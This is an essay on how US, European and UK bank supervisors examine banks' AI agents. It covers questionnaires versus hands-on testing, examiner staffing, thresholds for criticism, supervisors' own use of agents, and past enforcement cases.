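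In the ECB's 2024 cyber-resilience stress test, 109 banks answered questions about a fictional attack, and 28 of them also had to carry out a real recovery test and provide evidence of it. A similar exercise would suit AI agents. Every bank could describe how it would stop its most important agent, and a randomly chosen quarter could then have to stop it.

### What US examiners ask

In June 2026, OCC and Federal Reserve examiners were asking about AI during routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), which relays a Reuters report. They asked whether AI systems could access or infer data beyond their authorised limits, whether banks could shut the systems down, and whether vendors and their subcontractors met the banks' own standards. Mortgage Professional America's *Bank regulators ramp up AI scrutiny in lending and underwriting* adds that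 examiners asked banks to map their AI in lending, customer identity checks and sanctions screening.

Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026) report in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* that by October three top US regulators were asking whether banks used Chinese-developed technology, whether they used agents in cyber defence and whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems. The Bank of England and the ECB, meanwhile, were pressing banks to improve their recovery plans.

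All these reports rely on unnamed people, and they describe the questions as meant more for learning than for finding fault. In June, supervisors were "for now" concentrating on gathering information, according to the Reuters text in The Daily Record (2026). However, regulators told the Government Accountability Office that they had carried out examinations focused on AI, according to its May 2025 report. That doesn't establish whether examiners ran any systems themselves.

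A bank can easily say that it is able to shut an agent down, so an examiner can learn more by asking for a demonstration. She may find that the bank can cut off a refund agent in a minute but has nobody to handle the 800 extra disputes that then pile up every day.

### The state playbook

The playbook that state supervisors published for their examiners in September covers generative AI, according to PYMNTS's *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (2026). PYMNTS's *State Bank Regulators Give Examiners a Road Map for AI Oversight* (2026) notes that the playbook is relevant to financial technology companies as well as banks.

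A shared list of questions and documents should make examinations more consistent and help examiners who have never looked at a language model, but it also lets banks rehearse their answers. Publishing a list of tests would carry less of this risk, because a bank that knows the examiner will attempt a €201 refund can prepare only by making sure its software blocks the refund.

US insurance regulators have a similar tool, which shows another weakness of questionnaires. It relies on companies' own assessments of risk and materiality, according to the NAIC, the regulators' association. A company that reports limited or low-risk AI may get no further questions, though regulators can ask how it made its assessments. If a bank had rated its refund agent's risk too low, an examiner using a tool like this could skip the agent for the same reason the bank's validators did. Examining a few low-rated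 systems at random would help catch such errors.

The table shows how much these activities rely on the bank's own account.

| Activity | What the supervisor gets | Does anyone test a system? |
|---|---|---|
| ECB's IT Risk Questionnaire | Banks' assessments of themselves | No |
| ECB's AI workshops, 2025 | Presentations by 13 banks | No |
| ECB's action plans, 2026 | Banks' plans, then discussions | No |
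| ECB's on-site inspections | Files, interviews and access to systems | Inspectors can |
| ECB's cyber stress test, 2024 | Answers from 109 banks | Yes, 28 banks tested their recovery |
| US examiners' questions, 2026 | Answers and documents | Not in the published accounts |
| State playbook, 2026 | Answers and documents | Not its main method |
| FCA's AI Live Testing | Results from volunteers | Yes, firms do, with the FCA's help |

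### Who would do the testing?

Regulators have a hiring problem, according to PYMNTS's *Watchdogs Build Their Own Agents to Keep Up* (2026), and in the US some of the shortage is deliberate. A Senate Banking Committee letter cites a Wall Street Journal report from October 2025 that the Federal Reserve would cut its supervision staff by 30%. The cut applies to the Fed's central division in Washington, which was to shrink from nearly 500 posts to about 350. If the division's workload stayed the same, each remaining employee would have 43% more to do. Many of the examiners who visit banks work for the regional reserve banks, so the cut doesn't mean that 30% fewer people inspect banks. ABA Banking Journal's *Democrats demand Fed release info on bank supervision changes* (2026) relays concerns from current and former staff about Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, who had also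 told supervisors to focus on core financial risks.

The examiners who remain are getting some training. The Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), through which US agencies coordinate their examinations, has offered them several courses on AI, according to Tandem's *What are the regulators saying about artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026). But it had not issued an examination booklet on AI when Cain wrote *Preparing for AI Governance Examinations*. A new glossary of AI terms is meant for examiners as well as bankers, partly because people in supervision "are still learning", as someone involved with it says in Independent Banker's *AI risk management guides for community banks*. CSBS, the state supervisors' umbrella group, has set up an advisory group with experts from universities, non-profits and the financial industry. These experts can help state agencies understand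 AI, but those from the industry also have an interest in how strictly the agencies supervise it.

In Britain, hundreds of people applied for two senior AI jobs at the FCA, according to EconoTimes' *FCA Official Says Hundreds Applied for Senior AI Roles as Oversight Grows* (2026). That suggests the FCA can attract candidates for prominent posts, but these are probably easier to fill than jobs reading logs in a bank's back office. The FCA's workload is also growing. From autumn 2028, it is due to begin taking over anti-money-laundering supervision of about 60,000 businesses and sole practitioners.

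None of these figures measures how many examiners could run the tests on the refund agent, and it would be useful for authorities to publish that number. They can also borrow expertise. UK regulators can order a bank to pay for an outside specialist's report, which would deal with a shortage of skill at one bank. But the specialist may want more work from the same bank, and the regulator still needs someone who can judge the report's quality.

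Supervisors also need to know what the newest models can do. To judge whether a bank's action plan repairs flaws fast enough, the ECB has to know how quickly frontier models find them. It could learn this by using the models or from people who do. Buch directs banks to national cyber-response teams for threat intelligence, and the ECB could consult the same teams. This works for cyberattacks, where governments already employ specialists, but examiners have no comparable service to consult about whether a new model is worse at reading payslips.

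### How bad must a problem be before an examiner can object?

In October 2025 the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) proposed to concentrate supervision on material financial risks and to define an "unsafe or unsound practice", a phrase that gives them grounds for many enforcement actions. They argued that examiners had spent too much time on policies, procedures and paperwork that had little to do with whether a bank might fail. The Federal Reserve had separately proposed to make its ratings of large banks more lenient. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, opposed that proposal in a letter (Borter, 2025, *Warren Urges Fed to Scrap Proposal on Banks Ratings Framework*).

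The agencies' complaint has some basis. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings, yet supervisors had not made it deal in time with its losses from rising interest rates. Critics can cite the same case, because supervisors had noticed many problems but were too slow to escalate them.

In February 2026, Warren and four other Democrats asked the OCC and the FDIC to withdraw their proposal, writing that it would limit the agencies' ability to act against banks that take excessive risks (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). Their main argument was that examiners would have to ignore unlikely catastrophes and wait until harm was evident, when it might be too late, as American Banker's *Warren targets narrowed bank risk oversight proposal* reports. In October, Warren applied this argument to AI. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber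 Risks* reports that she asked regulators to scrap recent policies that set a higher threshold for issuing and escalating criticism, warning that these could obstruct the oversight needed to keep ahead of AI-enabled risks.

Bowman, too, said in September that boards and managers should be active in preventing cyber incidents, but that supervision should depend on a bank's size and complexity, according to Campbell (2026), in *Bowman*. Both sides therefore want banks to prevent AI-related failures, but they disagree about what an examiner may do when a bank has done too little to prevent them and nothing has gone wrong yet.

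Suppose an agent that releases large payments has a 1% chance each year of a fault that costs $2 billion. The expected loss is $20 million a year, which would justify spending a lot on prevention. But the fault is unlikely in any given year, so an examiner who must show that harm is likely can't object. The Democrats are right that requiring likely harm is a poor standard for rare, very large failures. The agencies could reply that an examiner can imagine dozens of such faults at any bank, and that her 1% estimate may be a guess.

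Smaller faults may not breach a purely financial standard. If the refund agent refuses 45 valid claims a day, at €50 each, the bank gains about €560,000 a year. A US examiner could still object to a similar agent, because the OCC's regulations also allow criticism of practices that hurt consumers or break the law, but she would first have to find the customers who were refused.

A higher bar for criticism makes independent testing more important. Examiners who must point to a specific danger, and not just a missing testing plan, need evidence, such as a payment that went through when it should have been blocked, or 15 bad decisions in a sample of 300. Collecting that evidence takes more time and skill than reading policies. The higher bar would do less damage if the agencies were also hiring people who could run such tests, but the Fed has been cutting supervision staff.

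### When the supervisor uses agents

The FCA hopes AI can make up for some of the shortage. In *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI*, its chief executive, Rathi (2026), said in June that it was exploring agentic AI as a "first responder" to speed up its monitoring of wholesale markets, using data sets that amount to a billion rows a day. Law360's *FCA Plans 'Agentic' Shift To AI-Powered Supervision* reports that in October the FCA announced plans to become an "agentic regulator", automating more supervisory work, analysing what firms do and intervening sooner. Agents could also help staff review cases and spot gaps in intelligence, while specialists keep the difficult judgements, according to a draft of a later speech by Rathi reported in EconoTimes' *U.K. Watchdog Weighs AI Assistance for Regulatory Case Reviews* (2026).

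Such tools could speed up information-gathering the most. An agent could read 110 action plans overnight and list the banks that set no deadlines, or match a million refunds to their log entries, compared with the examiner's 300. It could also help with testing, for example by asking a bank's chat assistant thousands of questions, but someone would still have to decide whether the results were acceptable.

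Market surveillance illustrates both the gains and the danger. Suppose software produces 10,000 alerts a day about suspicious trades, and 20 are genuine. An agent that passes on 90% of the genuine alerts and 2% of the others sends staff 218 a day. At half an hour each, these take 109 hours to investigate, compared with 5,000 hours for all the alerts. But the agent also dismisses two genuine cases a day, and nobody complains that they weren't investigated. If staff reread 100 dismissed alerts every day, they would find a genuine one about once in 49 working days. A fall in the agent's catch rate from 90% to 80% could go unnoticed for a year or more. To measure the rate properly, the FCA would have to plant known cases, as a bank would to test its reviewers.

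A bank that used such an agent would have to show the FCA that it understood the risks and had suitable controls. Rathi's June speech gives no error rates or test results for the FCA's own tools. That is understandable for something the FCA was still exploring, but it would not be once an agent decides which cases staff see. Supervisors recognise the problem. Central Banking's *AI ‘toys’ must be properly embedded, supervisors say* (2026) reports that some of them made that point in November, and that authorities are trying to balance agility against strong data and governance. The FCA answers to Parliament and the courts, but no supervisor routinely inspects its models. It could partly make up for this by publishing the results of an independent validation.

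Banks will also adapt to having a machine read their action plans. A compliance team could run its plan through a similar language model and reword it until the model flagged no problems. And if the FCA's agent and the bank's assistant use related models, the agent may miss the assistant's mistakes, since language models tend to share errors. FCA staff would themselves need to read some plans and test some assistants, chosen at random, to find out what the agent misses.

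### The few public cases

Public enforcement cases about automated decisions in finance mostly concern older or simpler systems than the ones banks are now adopting. In December 2022, the CFPB ordered Wells Fargo to pay $3.7 billion over a long list of failings, including a faulty automated filter that wrongly flagged deposits as possible fraud, after which the bank froze customers' accounts for at least two weeks on average. Earlier that year, the bureau fined the savings app Hello Digit $2.7 million because the algorithm that moved money out of users' bank accounts caused overdrafts the company had promised would not happen. In July 2025, the student lender Earnest agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million to settle claims, including that it had failed to test its AI lending models for unfair effects. Only Wells Fargo is a bank, and none of the three cases concerned a language model or an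 AI agent.

After complaints in 2019 about Apple Card credit limits, New York's financial regulator analysed data on nearly 400,000 applicants to Goldman Sachs, the card's issuer. It reported in 2021 that it had found no unlawful discrimination against women, though it criticised the card's customer service and lack of transparency. The regulator could test the lending decisions without explaining how the model worked because it had the applications and the results.

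US examination findings are confidential, so a bank may have received, and fixed, a serious criticism of its AI without anyone outside hearing of it. A short list of public cases therefore doesn't show that banks' AI is working well, or that supervisors are ignoring it. Secrecy encourages banks to be frank with examiners, but it also keeps them from learning from each other's mistakes. Supervisors could publish anonymised findings each year, with the number of AI systems their staff tested, the number that failed and how long banks took to fix them.
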